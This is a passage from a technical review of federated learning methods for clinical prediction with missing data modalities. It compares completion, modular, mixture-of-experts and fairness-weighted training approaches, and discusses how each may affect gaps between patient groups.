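| ProMoE-FL | 87.5 | 79.7 |
| Zeros, with the public set in training | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Borrowed reports (CAR-MFL) | 87.3 | 86.1 |

Generating the missing reports worked worse than filling in zeros, whereas Saha and colleagues found that generating them worked best. A likely reason is that R2Gen had less training data. It learned from about 2,200 image-report pairs at each of two hospitals, while the generator they used had roughly ten times as many at one hospital.

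ProMoE-FL beat the feature imputation network in all nine mixes of hospitals with different data sources that Chhetri and colleagues tested. Its use of multiple experts may not be the reason, because switching to a single expert lowered the AUROC in the table's last column from 79.7 to 79.0, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of 1.5 over three runs.

When the hospitals come from different sources, MIMIC-CXR is left out of training unless the public set is used, since that set's 1,000 patients also come from MIMIC-CXR. Adding them raised the zero-filling result from 72.8 to 82.5, higher than any method achieved without them. A federation that wants its model to work at a new hospital may therefore gain more from a small labelled sample of that hospital's patients than from completion.

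Filling in zeros is also a weak baseline. In another mix of hospitals, four had only X-rays, four had only reports and two had both. Zeros gave 80.3, random numbers 85.7 and the feature imputation network 88.8. Random numbers, which contain no information about the patient, gave almost two-thirds of the network's improvement over zeros.

The results show that completion makes hospitals without reports more useful in training. Every test patient had both an X-ray and a real report, so the experiments didn't test whether completion improves the diagnosis of a patient who has no report.

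### Correcting the prediction

FedCoRe, a method by Roth and colleagues, is for patients who lack a modality at prediction time. It freezes a trained classifier, so any change in performance must come from the completion step.

For every patient who has modality $t$ and at least one other, a hospital runs the classifier twice. The first run uses everything and gives the score $\ell_i^{+t}$. The second withholds $t$ and gives the score $\ell_i^{-t}$, along with the classifier's internal features, $h_i^{-t}$. (These scores are logits, which the classifier turns into probabilities as its last step.) A correction network $C$ then learns to estimate the difference from $h_i^{-t}$, which is available even for patients who never had the modality:

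$$\tilde{\ell}_i = \ell_i^{-t} + \alpha\, C(h_i^{-t})$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the correction to apply, and $\alpha = 0$ leaves the prediction unchanged. In a simplified case with one score, suppose a patient scores −3.0 (a 4.7% risk) without the ECG and −2.2 (a 10% risk) with it. The ideal correction is then 0.8.

For ECGs, the network minimises

$$\text{CE}(\tilde{\ell}_i, y_i) + 4\left\lVert \tilde{\ell}_i - \ell_i^{+t} \right\rVert^2$$

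The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises predictions that disagree with what happened to the patient. The second penalises their distance from the prediction made with the ECG.

#### Who trains the correction

The server averages the correction networks, weighting each hospital by its number of valid pairs $P_k$, meaning patients who have $t$ and something else:

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{P_k}{\sum_j P_j}\,\theta_k$$

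A hospital with no valid pairs gets zero weight, so it can't dilute the correction. In the four-hospital example at the start, Hospitals 1 and 2 would train the correction for missing reports, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43 if all their patients had both an X-ray and a report. Hospital 3 could then use it for its X-ray-only patients. Only Hospital 4 would train the correction for missing ECGs, using patients whose other data are health records. That correction would be unreliable at the other hospitals because they hold no health records.

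#### When to decline

Before using a correction, FedCoRe tests it on validation patients. A candidate $c$ combines a source (one hospital's network or the average) with a strength, and $c_0$ is no correction. The rule is

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_c V_{\text{miss}}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{miss}}(c) \ge V_{\text{miss}}(c_0), \quad V_{\text{safe}}(c) \ge V_{\text{safe}}(c_0) - \epsilon$$

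$V_{\text{miss}}$ is the AUROC for patients without the modality. $V_{\text{safe}}$ is an optional check that the correction does little harm elsewhere, for example to patients with complete data. If no candidate passes, the original prediction stands.

#### Results for missing ECGs

Roth and colleagues built their cohort from MIMIC records with health data, plus a chest X-ray and an ECG taken within six hours of each other. The cohort has 13,914 hospital encounters from 11,331 patients. In 304 encounters (2.2%), the patient went on a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died within 48 hours. The test set has 2,081 encounters, including 42 with one of these outcomes. All patients had all three modalities, and the researchers simulated four hospitals by masking some of the modalities.

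| Prediction | AUROC | Gain over no correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With the ECG | 0.6627 | |
| ECG withheld, no correction | 0.5781 | |
| ECG withheld, averaged correction | 0.6195 | 0.0415 (0.0023 to 0.0778) |
| ECG withheld, correction chosen by validation | 0.7235 | 0.1455 (0.0617 to 0.2213) |

The averaged correction recovered 49% of the loss, but this estimate rests on 42 positive cases, so the true gain could be close to zero. In a control where no hospital had patients with all three modalities, no correction helped, and the rule left the predictions unchanged.

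The AUROC of 0.7235 can't be a recovery of the ECG, because perfectly reproducing the ECG's effect would only bring it back to 0.6627, the result with the real ECG. The correction network also learns from patients' outcomes, so it can pick up signals in the X-ray and health record that the frozen classifier used badly, which in effect makes it a second classifier. Roth and colleagues likewise interpret the result as a correction of the classifier rather than ECG recovery.

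The choice of strengths also suggests that the network didn't learn the ECG's effect at its true size. If it had, the right strength would be 1, but the options were 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12. The same doubt applies to the averaged correction. Its AUROC of 0.6195 is below the result with the ECG, but that doesn't prove that the gain came from estimating the ECG.

The validation step chose among up to 11 sources with only 44 positive cases. The improvement was about as large on the test patients as on the validation patients, so luck in that choice doesn't explain the whole gain. But the averaged network reached only 0.6195 at its best strength. The higher figure must therefore depend on other sources, such as a network from a single hospital, so it is weak evidence for averaging corrections across hospitals.

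The model would also still raise many false alarms. The chosen correction increased its average precision, roughly the share of flagged patients who get worse, from 3.8% to 5.0%.

#### Why the X-ray correction stayed off

For X-rays, Roth and colleagues used a different frozen classifier and five random seeds. Withholding the X-ray lowered the average AUROC from 0.704 to 0.557, and correction raised it to 0.644. Correction made no difference for one seed, and only two of the five intervals for the gain excluded zero. Averaging the corrections across hospitals gave a smaller mean gain of 0.034 and helped in 8 of 12 runs.

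Those tests hid the X-ray from patients who had complete data. Roth and colleagues then tested FedCoRe on patients whose simulated records already lacked an X-ray. For these patients, the correction strength selected using validation data was zero, so FedCoRe kept the original predictions. Roth and colleagues don't explain why these patients didn't see the same gain. Some of them may have lacked other data too, which would give the correction less information to use.

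The rule was useful here because a team that saw only the first test would probably have turned on the correction. Generating substitute X-ray inputs for the classifier was worse still. They failed validation, and using them anyway lowered the AUROC by 0.082.

### When completion could widen a group gap

Completion learns from patients who received the test and is then applied to patients who didn't. This is sound if the test is missing at random. If doctors order tests for reasons the record doesn't contain, the learned relation may be wrong for untested patients, who are more common in some groups than in others.

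Suppose that at hospitals with ECGs, doctors order one for nearly everyone over 60, and most of the results are reassuring. The correction learns to lower the predicted risk for patients over 60 who have no ECG. At another hospital, patients from a poorer group go without ECGs because they can't easily get them, and they tend to arrive sicker. The model predicts a risk of 35% for one of these patients, which is above the alert threshold of 30%, but the correction lowers it to 27%. The model then raises no alert, even though the patient's ECG would have been abnormal.

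How much this affects the group gap depends on how many patients receive a correction. Let $u_g$ be the share of sick patients in group $g$ who lack the test, and $s_g$ the change in sensitivity that completion brings them. If nothing changes for tested patients, the amount by which group A's sensitivity exceeds group B's changes by

$$u_A s_A - u_B s_B$$

In a hypothetical example, 10% of sick patients in group A and 40% in group B lack the test. If completion raises sensitivity for these untested patients by 12 points in group A and 4 points in group B, the sensitivity gap between A and B changes by $1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4$ points. The gap narrows slightly, even though the gain per untested patient is three times as large in group A, because four times the share of group B's sick patients lack the test. If completion instead lowers sensitivity by 5 points for group B's untested patients, the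 gap widens by 3.2 points. Completion is therefore most dangerous when it makes predictions worse for the group with fewer tests, rather than just improving them less.

#### What theory says about unequal errors

Errors can differ between groups even when doctors choose whom to test at random within each group. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, analysed the simplest case, in which an analyst replaces every missing value with the same number. With the best possible number, the difference between the two groups' average squared errors is

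$$\left|(p_1 - p_0)(m_1 - m_0)^2 + (v_0 - v_1)\right|$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the missing values, $m_g$ its average and $v_g$ its variance. Suppose group 1 has 80% of the missing values and an average of 60, while group 0 has an average of 50 and the same variance. The best single number is 58, which is 2 away from group 1's average and 8 away from group 0's.

In that case, the group with more missing values gets the better estimate. The federated methods reverse this because they learn from patients who have the modality. A group that seldom gets the test is rare among those patients, so the estimates will tend to fit the other group better.

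Jeong and colleagues also proved that a model can become less fair if its users fill in missing data differently from its developers. CondI is vulnerable to this problem because its classifier trains on incomplete recordings and then predicts from filled-in ones. Finally, Jeong and colleagues showed that no single way of filling in missing data guarantees fairness for every later prediction task.

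### Group-level evidence

None of the federated studies described here compares how well completion works across race, sex or age groups. The closest evidence concerns rare findings, but patients who share a rare finding are not a demographic group. CAR-MFL held up better than zero-filling for fractures and lung lesions as fewer hospitals had reports.

The only direct measurement here comes from pooled data. *Translating MRI to PET through Conditional Diffusion Models with Enhanced Pathology Awareness* (Li, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) presents PASTA, a model that uses an MRI scan and clinical data, such as age and cognitive test scores, to generate a PET scan showing how much glucose each part of the brain uses. Among 123 test patients, the average error was 3.5% of the brightness range for men and 3.4% for women. Across age groups, it ranged from 3.3% for people in their sixties to 3.7%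 for those over 80. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but the groups are small, and an average over the whole brain can hide an error in the few regions that reveal Alzheimer's disease. Li and colleagues did not compare races. Every patient also had a real PET scan, so the test can't measure how well the model works for people who were never offered one.

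Like FedCoRe's best correction, PASTA's generated scans outperformed real data on one measure. A classifier for detecting Alzheimer's disease had an AUROC of 91.6 with the generated scans and 89.0 with real PET scans. The cognitive scores used to generate the scans may explain this, since a classifier given MRI and the same clinical data reached 89.2.

Jeanselme and colleagues found that when single values are missing rather than whole modalities, changing the filling method can reverse which ethnic group a model serves worse. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reports a related result for non-medical data such as census records. On average, filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar people gave the least fair models, and deleting incomplete records gave the fairest, but a hospital can't use deletion for a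 patient who needs a diagnosis.

FedCoRe's validation rule could provide the missing evidence. It requires only the untested patients' outcomes, not what their tests would have shown, so a hospital could run it separately for each group on patients who really went without a test. The obstacle is the small number of patients. If a group made up 15% of the 44 positive validation cases, the hospital would have to base its decision on about seven patients.

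### Filling the gap or leaving it

Several studies on pooled records suggest that a model can do as well or better by ignoring missing data than by estimating it. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) removed clinical values at random from the records of a kidney cohort. Masking, which makes the model skip missing values, beat imputation at every level of missing data over five runs.

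*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) used hospital data to compare a simple baseline with three specialised methods for missing modalities, including one that generates the missing features by diffusion. None of the three was reliably better than the baseline.

Both experiments removed data artificially, whereas Liang and colleagues used records with naturally missing modalities. Imputation did worse there too. Filling gaps with averages gave an AUROC of 0.680 for predicting readmission, compared with 0.735 for their model, which accounts for which modalities each patient has. Their model was most accurate for patients with complete records, and most completion methods are tested on such patients.

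## Models that use whichever modalities a patient has

A classifier can work with incomplete records if its developers build it to leave missing inputs out of the calculation. This avoids the errors that come from filling in missing data, but the model has to combine inputs that vary from patient to patient, and the server has to average parts of the model that only some hospitals can train.

### A separate module for each input

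Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, present FedMoDN, a model for clinics that record different things about their patients. They tested it on children's visits to primary care facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. The task was to recognise eight conditions, including malaria, anaemia and pneumonia, from 30 variables such as heart rate, cough and haemoglobin. They trained it on data from 30 facilities with at most 500 patients each.

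FedMoDN keeps a running summary of the patient, $s$, which is a list of numbers that starts at zero. Each variable $f$ has its own small network, $\theta_f$, which takes the current summary and the variable's value $x_f$ and returns a new summary:

$$s \leftarrow \theta_f(s, x_f)$$

If a child has no haemoglobin result, the model skips the haemoglobin network and puts nothing in its place. A separate network for each diagnosis then turns the summary of the child's recorded data into the probability of that diagnosis. A clinic only has to store the networks for the variables it records and the conditions it diagnoses.

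FedMoDN's robustness depends on how its modules are trained. During training, it takes the variables in random order and makes a prediction after each one, so every child's record also serves as many incomplete records. When Trottet and colleagues fixed the order instead, the model did equally well on the original test records, but it did worse than an ordinary network with a fixed set of inputs once they hid more variables. The same happened when they kept the random order but made predictions only at the end.

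The ordinary network was a fairly strong comparison. It filled in missing values with averages, and it was also trained with variables hidden at random. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most of the sick patients and raises few false alarms.

| Extra variables hidden in the test records | FedMoDN's relative gain in AUPRC |
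|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 70% | 22% |

These are percentages of the ordinary network's score, so a 22% gain would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.61. At 18 facilities that took no part in training, FedMoDN had an average AUPRC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary network.

Federation helped most visibly where there were few cases. At one clinic with very few cases of anaemia and malaria, a model trained only on local records gave weight to implausible signs such as neck stiffness, whereas FedMoDN used the haemoglobin value and the malaria test, as a doctor would.

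Trottet and colleagues hid single variables at random, however, so the table doesn't show what happens when a hospital lacks a whole modality or when some groups of children get fewer tests. The diagnoses are also more predictable than a doctor's would be, because they came from a decision-support program that applies fixed rules to some of the same variables.

### Averaging each part over the hospitals that can train it

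FedMoDN, like several other methods, avoids diluted encoder updates by averaging each part only over the hospitals that trained it. If $H_j$ is the set of hospitals that trained part $j$ in a round, and $v_{k,j}$ is the weight of hospital $k$, the server computes

$$\theta_j = \frac{\sum_{k \in H_j} v_{k,j}\,\theta_{k,j}}{\sum_{k \in H_j} v_{k,j}}$$

If no hospital trained the part, it stays as it was.

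Methods differ in how they weight hospitals. FedMoDN gives every facility a weight of 1. Flux, a method for records with missing modalities, weights each hospital by the number of records that contain the modality, and in FedCoRe, Roth and colleagues use the number of valid pairs. As with whole models, equal weights give each patient at a small hospital more influence than a patient at a large one. But if one hospital has 1,800 ECGs and another has 200, equal weighting would base half of the shared ECG encoder on the 200 recordings.

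Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ClusMFL*, tested the effect of record-based weights alone, using brain scans from 915 people who had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Of ten simulated hospitals, four had only MRI, four had only PET, and two had a mixture. Changing only the averaging weights raised the AUROC from 67.9 to 72.1 (out of 100), but F1 stayed at about 52.7. The AUROC varied by 3 to 5 points between test folds, so the benefit is uncertain.

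Their full method, ClusMFL, also uses clustering, which groups similar patients rather than similar hospitals. For each modality and diagnosis, a hospital clusters its patients' features and sends the server the centre and size of each cluster. When a patient in training has only an MRI scan, the classifier pairs the MRI features with each PET centre for the same diagnosis, giving larger clusters more weight. For a new patient, whose diagnosis is unknown, it puts zeros in place of the missing scan.

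Clusters can keep an unusual form of a disease separate, whereas a single class prototype would average it with the other forms. But a small cluster has little influence on training, so patients with that form may benefit little. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.8 across two MRI-only hospitals, two PET-only hospitals and six mixed ones, compared with 69.4 for the best existing method. Accuracy was 56.9%, not far above the 49% that a model would get by predicting mild cognitive impairment for everyone.

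Flux and ClusMFL still average across all hospitals the parts of the model that combine modalities and make the prediction, weighting each hospital by its total number of records. Hospitals' updates to those parts can therefore still conflict.

### Flux and the strength of the evidence

A masked fusion step combines only the modalities that are present. In a common version, modality $m$ has a learned score $u_m$, and its share of the combined summary is

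$$w_m = \frac{a_m e^{u_m}}{\sum_j a_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $a_m$ is 1 if the patient has the modality and 0 if not. If three modalities have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is missing, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The shares always add up to 1, so the summary for a patient with one weak test can look as definite as the summary for a patient with every test.

Flux, which Orzikulova and colleagues published in August 2026, takes account of this during training. For each patient, training works like this:

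1. An encoder summarises each modality that is present.
2. A small confidence network for each modality tries to predict the diagnosis from that summary alone. It also outputs a temperature $\tau_m$, which divides its scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the prediction less certain. With two possible diagnoses and scores that differ by 2, a temperature of 1 gives the likelier one a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 gives 73%.
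3. Flux combines the temperatures of the modalities that are present (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

$$\tau_f = \left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\tau_m^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

4. The masked fusion step combines the summaries, and a shared prediction head learns from the result in the ordinary way, without any temperature.
5. A second prediction head, private to the hospital, learns from the same combined summary, but with its scores divided by $\tau_f$. Its errors change only the private head, and the encoders and fusion step learn nothing from them.
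6. The hospital sends everything except the private head to the server.

At prediction time, the hospital adds the scores from the two heads.

Suppose a patient's clinical assessments have a temperature of 0.5, their MRI scan 1 and their biospecimen measurements 2. The combined temperature is 0.44, which would rise to 0.45 without the biospecimen measurements and to 0.89 without the clinical assessments. Losing a reliable modality therefore raises the combined temperature much more than losing an unreliable one.

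A higher temperature reduces a patient's influence on the private head early in training, because the signal from each patient's record contains the factor $1/\tau_f$. The patient without clinical assessments starts with about half the influence of the patient with everything. Later, the higher temperature also keeps that patient's prediction less certain, which partly offsets this. If one group more often lacks its most informative test, the private head may at first learn less from that group. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it by patient group.

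Flux also doesn't use the temperature at prediction time, so a missing test doesn't directly make the final prediction less confident. In an activity recognition experiment, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.162 for Flux and 0.163 for FedRoD, an existing method that has a private head but no temperatures.

#### Results for Alzheimer's disease

Orzikulova and colleagues divided the Alzheimer's records among five simulated hospitals with similar mixes of diagnoses and missing tests. They deleted whole modalities from some hospitals to create moderate and high differences between hospitals. In the extreme setting, they instead grouped patients by the exact set of modalities in their records, so each hospital had a different set. These are the average F1 scores. MOON is an existing method that keeps each hospital's features close to those of the shared model.

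| Differences between hospitals | FedAvg | MOON | FedRoD | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.572 | 0.542 | 0.568 |
| Moderate | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.521 | 0.533 |
| High | 0.516 | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.533 |
| Extreme | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.389 | 0.395 |

When the hospitals were alike, FedAvg matched Flux, and MOON did slightly better than both. Flux beat MOON by 0.001 when the hospitals differed moderately and by 0.003 when they differed highly, but both gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs. Neither MOON nor FedAvg was designed for missing modalities.

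Flux clearly outperformed both only in the extreme setting, and most of that advantage seems to come from the private head, since FedRoD did nearly as well there. Patients with different sets of tests may also have different diagnoses, so a private head might improve results simply by learning how common each diagnosis is at its own hospital. The other three settings were designed without this population skew.

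The private head is also a limitation, because a hospital that took no part in training doesn't have one. It would have to use the shared head alone or train a private head of its own. Orzikulova and colleagues did not test Flux at an unseen hospital.

Keeping the temperature out of the shared parts is better supported. In activity recognition with very different clients, the average F1 was 0.549 with the temperature in both heads and 0.583 with it only in the private head.

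### Experts chosen by modality pattern

The router in a mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of the input to a few of the experts. One expert could specialise in clinical assessments from patients who have no scan, and another in assessments that come with an MRI. In a federation, however, hospitals can train different experts for the same task. If expert 5 handles assessments at one hospital and genetic data at another, averaging its two copies mixes parameters trained for different tasks.

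MedMix, by Orzikulova and colleagues, has 16 experts for the Alzheimer's data and uses two at a time. Its router receives the features, modality and position of each piece of input, along with a mask showing which modalities the patient has. The router can therefore treat the same assessment differently depending on which other modalities are present.

To keep routers consistent across hospitals, each hospital summarises how often its router chooses each expert for each modality pattern. The server averages these summaries into a target, and training at each hospital penalises the router for deviating from it. Hospitals also hide some modalities during training, which gives their models more examples of the patterns that are common across the federation.

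The server then matches experts by what they do, whatever their number. It runs a hospital's average inputs through all the experts and compares the outputs. Expert $e$ at hospital $k$ becomes

$$\tilde{g}_{k,e} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{k,e} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne k}\sum_{e'} \beta_{j,e'}\,g_{j,e'}$$

where $g$ stands for an expert's parameters and the weights $\beta$ are larger for experts at other hospitals that give similar outputs. Each hospital ends up with its own version of the experts. Ordinary FedAvg combines the rest of the model, including the encoders.

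#### How the hospitals differed

Orzikulova and colleagues tested MedMix on three main splits of the data. In each, the hospitals begin with similar mixes of outcomes and naturally missing data. The balanced split leaves the records as they are. For the medium and high splits, the researchers draw a probability for each hospital and use it to decide which modalities that hospital keeps.

| Split | Average chance of keeping a modality, Alzheimer's | Expected number kept, of 4 | Average chance, mortality | Expected number kept, of 3 |
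|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | all kept | 4 | all kept | 3 |
| Medium | 85% | 3.4 | 75% | 2.25 |
| High | 30% | 1.2 | 30% | 0.9 |

A hospital that would otherwise lose every modality keeps one chosen at random. In other versions of these splits, each remaining modality in a patient's record also has a 30% chance of being removed.

The high split is very severe, leaving a typical hospital with only one or two types of data. It also removes patients who then have no data, so if a hospital loses clinical assessments, patients who had nothing else drop out of both training and testing. Flux's Alzheimer's experiments apply the same rule. Patients with the fewest tests are the most likely to be removed, so the scores may look better than they would if the model had to serve everyone.

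On the Alzheimer's task, MedMix's F1 averaged 0.530 across all settings, compared with 0.513 for FlexMoE, an earlier mixture-of-experts model. FlexMoE scored higher on the balanced split (0.568 to 0.560), and MedMix scored higher on the high split (0.546 to 0.507). For predicting death within a year, MedMix averaged 0.567 and the next best methods averaged 0.564, a difference too small to choose between them.

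Much of the lead on the Alzheimer's task came from the basic architecture. The model still averaged 0.523 without the special routing, alignment and expert matching. Those additions helped most when every hospital had a unique set of modalities, raising F1 from 0.446 to 0.481.

### Patients whose data are split between hospitals

The methods above assume that one hospital holds all of a patient's data. *BlendFL* (Guerra-Manzanares, El-Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) also covers patients whose data is split between hospitals, such as an X-ray at one and a health record at another. The hospitals first match their patients, either through a shared list of identifiers or with a cryptographic method that finds the patients they have in common. Each hospital then sends features from its data to the server, which trains a joint classifier on the paired features and returns the error signals the hospitals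 use to improve their encoders.

BlendFL also trains a classifier for each modality alone, so a hospital can make predictions from whichever modalities it holds. With two modalities, this takes three classifiers. A separate classifier for every combination of four modalities would take 15, and some would have very few patients to train on.

The server weights each hospital's model by how much it improves the score on a shared validation set. If three models change the score by 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. This makes it harder for a badly trained model to damage the shared one. But a hospital with unusual patients could also get zero weight, because a model that helps those patients may not improve a score based mostly on other patients. The validation set is a sample of the hospitals' data held at the server, which reduces the privacy gained by keeping records local.

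Using both intensive care records and chest X-rays, BlendFL recognised 25 conditions with an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.722 for the best existing federated method. For predicting death in hospital, the AUROCs were 0.865 and 0.849. However, BlendFL's classifier for health records alone recognised the 25 conditions better than its classifier for both modalities, with an AUROC of 0.753.

The kernel method by Wu and colleagues, 2D-FedSMKL (November 2026), is also designed for data split by both site and modality. Its encoders are fixed in advance, and each data holder computes its part of the update. After every exchange, the combined update matches the one that pooled data would give, apart from rounding errors.

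The method accounts for missing data by applying inverse probability weights to each modality's score instead of to whole records. Suppose an ECG should add 1 to the score and half of similar patients have an ECG. The method then adds 2 for patients with an ECG and 0 for those without, which gives the right average but the wrong score for each patient.

This may be why the correction did little. On two activity-recognition datasets, F1 at the worst site was 0.857 and 0.787 with the correction, compared with 0.856 and 0.788 for FedAvg. Although the method was designed to leave missing features unfilled, Wu and colleagues also tried estimating them from the modality that everyone had, and this version did better in validation on both datasets. It raised the first score to 0.882 and left the second at 0.787.

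### Why a better average can leave a gap between groups

A model can improve for everyone and still widen the gap between patient groups. In the earlier example with one optional test, 90% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B had the test, and the gap in sensitivity between the groups was 4.5 points. If a new model raises sensitivity from 85% to 92% with the test and from 70% to 74% without it, both groups gain, but the gap grows to 5.4 points. If the new model reaches 87% and 76% instead, the gap narrows to 3.3 points. The gap narrows only when sensitivity improves more for patients without the test than for patients with it, and an average score doesn't show whether this happened.

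Patients with rare combinations of data are the least likely to benefit. In the four-hospital example at the start, no hospital has both ECGs and X-rays. A new patient with both would get a prediction from two trained encoders, but the fusion step would not have been trained on those two modalities together. Masking lets the model produce a prediction for any combination, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is good.

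MedMix sets a routing target for a pattern only if at least two hospitals each have at least 160 pieces of input for it. This prevents a few patients from setting an unreliable target for everyone, but patients with rarer patterns get no help from the alignment. If one group has those patterns more often, the method could help that group less.

The studies report little that would reveal such a problem:

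| Method | Scores by hospital | Scores by available data | Scores by patient group | Unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMoDN | distribution in the supplement | only by share of variables hidden | none in the main results | yes |
| Flux | average only | none | none | no |
| MedMix | average only | none | none | no |
| BlendFL | none | each modality and both together | none | no |
| ClusMFL | average only | none | none | no |
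| 2D-FedSMKL | average and worst site | none | none | no |

2D-FedSMKL reports performance at the worst site because its training gives extra weight to sites with high losses. In a simulation with three sites, this weighting raised the worst site's AUROC from 0.612 to 0.622 but lowered the average from 0.736 to 0.723. Outside medicine, *Federated Cross-Modal Retrieval with Missing Modalities via Semantic Routing and Adapter Personalization* (2026) also reports the worst client's score for matching images with text. With half the modalities missing, it was 0.45, compared with 0.43 under FedAvg.

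Researchers could often report scores by age or sex without collecting new data. For example, FedMoDN's 30 inputs include both, so researchers could use the same test records to check whether its advantage at 70% masking is as large for infants as for older children.

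## Training objectives that protect the worst-served hospital or patient group

FedAvg minimises the average loss over all records, so it can serve a small hospital or patient group badly if that lowers the average. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training objective. Their methods assume that every hospital holds the same types of data, and their experiments test fairness only when no modalities are missing.

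### Weighting hospitals by their losses

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, objected that FedAvg's weights reflect how many records each client happened to supply. The people who later use the model may be a very different mix. Agnostic federated learning prepares for the worst mix:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixes the developer considers possible. If $\Lambda$ includes every mix, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training minimises that loss. In practice, the server alternates between improving the model under the current weights and raising the weights of clients with high losses.

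Mohri and colleagues proved that the two objectives can give different models even with unlimited data. In a medical version of their example, two equally large hospitals see patients with the same X-ray finding. The disease is present in all of these patients at Hospital A and in half of those at Hospital B. The model must give the same probability of disease for the finding at both hospitals.

| Training minimises | Predicted risk | Loss at Hospital A | Loss at Hospital B |
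|---|---|---|---|
| the average loss | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| the worst hospital's loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Hospital B's loss falls by 0.14 and Hospital A's rises by 0.41. The losses become equal mainly because Hospital A's patients get worse predictions, which critics call leveling down.

A very small hospital can also dominate this kind of training. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the theoretical guarantee depends on the number of samples at the smallest client. If a hospital with records from only 50 patients has the highest loss, training fits the model largely to those patients.

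Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a gentler version called q-fair federated learning, which raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight. Differentiating the formula shows that each client's gradient is weighted in proportion to $p_k F_k^q$. Suppose a large hospital has 80% of the records and a loss of 0.2, while a small one has 5% of the records and a loss of 0.6. With $q=0$, which is FedAvg's objective, the large hospital has 16 times the small one's weight. With $q=1$ it has 5.3 times the small one's weight, and with $q=3$ the small hospital has 1.7 times the large one's. The extra weight shrinks as the small hospital's loss falls. A very large $q$ gives the same result as minimising the worst client's loss.

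In their experiments, this reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average without changing average accuracy. But they defined fairness as similar accuracy on every device, which doesn't rule out gaps between patient groups.

### Weighting patient groups across hospitals

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, minimise the loss of the worst-served patient group instead, wherever its members are treated:

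$$\min_w \max_a r_a(w), \qquad r_a(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_{a,k}}{n_a}\, r_{a,k}(w)$$

Here $r_{a,k}$ is the average loss for group $a$ at hospital $k$, and $n_{a,k}$ is the number of its patients there, out of $n_a$ in total. Their algorithm, FedMinMax, repeats four steps:

1. The server sends every hospital the model and a weight for each group.
2. Each hospital takes one training step on all its records, weighting each patient by group.
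3. It returns the new model and its average loss for each group.
4. The server averages the models, pools the group losses, and raises the weights of groups with high losses.

In the earlier federation where a minority group made up 490 of 10,000 records, giving that group half of the objective would make each of its patients count 10.2 times as much as if all patients were weighted equally, at both the large and the small hospital. The single local step also avoids client drift. Papadaki and colleagues proved that FedMinMax produces the same model as centralized training with the same objective, but it would probably need many more communication rounds than FedAvg.

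Weighting hospitals can't always protect the worst-served patient group. If a group makes up 10% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, its share of the objective stays between 10% and 40% however the server weights the two hospitals, but protecting the group might require a share of 50%. Papadaki and colleagues proved that protecting the worst-served client also protects the worst-served group if, for every group, some client has only members of that group, though few hospitals serve only one group.

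In tests with 40 clients on census data and photographs, agnostic federated learning matched FedMinMax only when each client held a single group. A version of FedMinMax with a separate weight for each group at each client raised the worst group's loss from 0.307 to 0.346 on images of clothing when every client had members of every group. With 10 clients, the two versions were nearly equal, so the higher loss probably came from the small number of records behind each weight.

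The theory assumes that patients in a given group have the same distribution of data and outcomes at every hospital. This assumption fails if one hospital has ECGs and another has only X-rays, so the proof doesn't cover federations with missing modalities.

### Loss gap parity and hospitals with harder cases

A high loss doesn't always mean that a hospital is badly served. An intensive care unit may have patients whose outcomes are hard for any model to predict, and a hospital with an old scanner may have blurry images. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, therefore compare each client's loss with the best it could achieve alone:

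$$r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$$

$F_k^*$ is the lowest loss that a model trained only on client $k$'s data can reach. Loss gap parity means that $r_k$ is about the same for every client.

Suppose Hospital A treats routine cases and could reach a loss of 0.20 alone, while Hospital B treats complex cases and could reach only 0.60. Requiring equal losses would force Hospital A's loss up to at least 0.60, because Hospital B can't do better than that. Now suppose a shared model has losses of 0.30 at Hospital A and 0.65 at Hospital B. Methods based on raw loss would give Hospital B more weight, even though Hospital A's loss is 0.10 higher than it could reach alone and Hospital B's is only 0.05 higher.

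Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty for differences between the gaps:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left[F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k' \ne k}\left(r_k(w) - r_{k'}(w)\right)^2\right]$$

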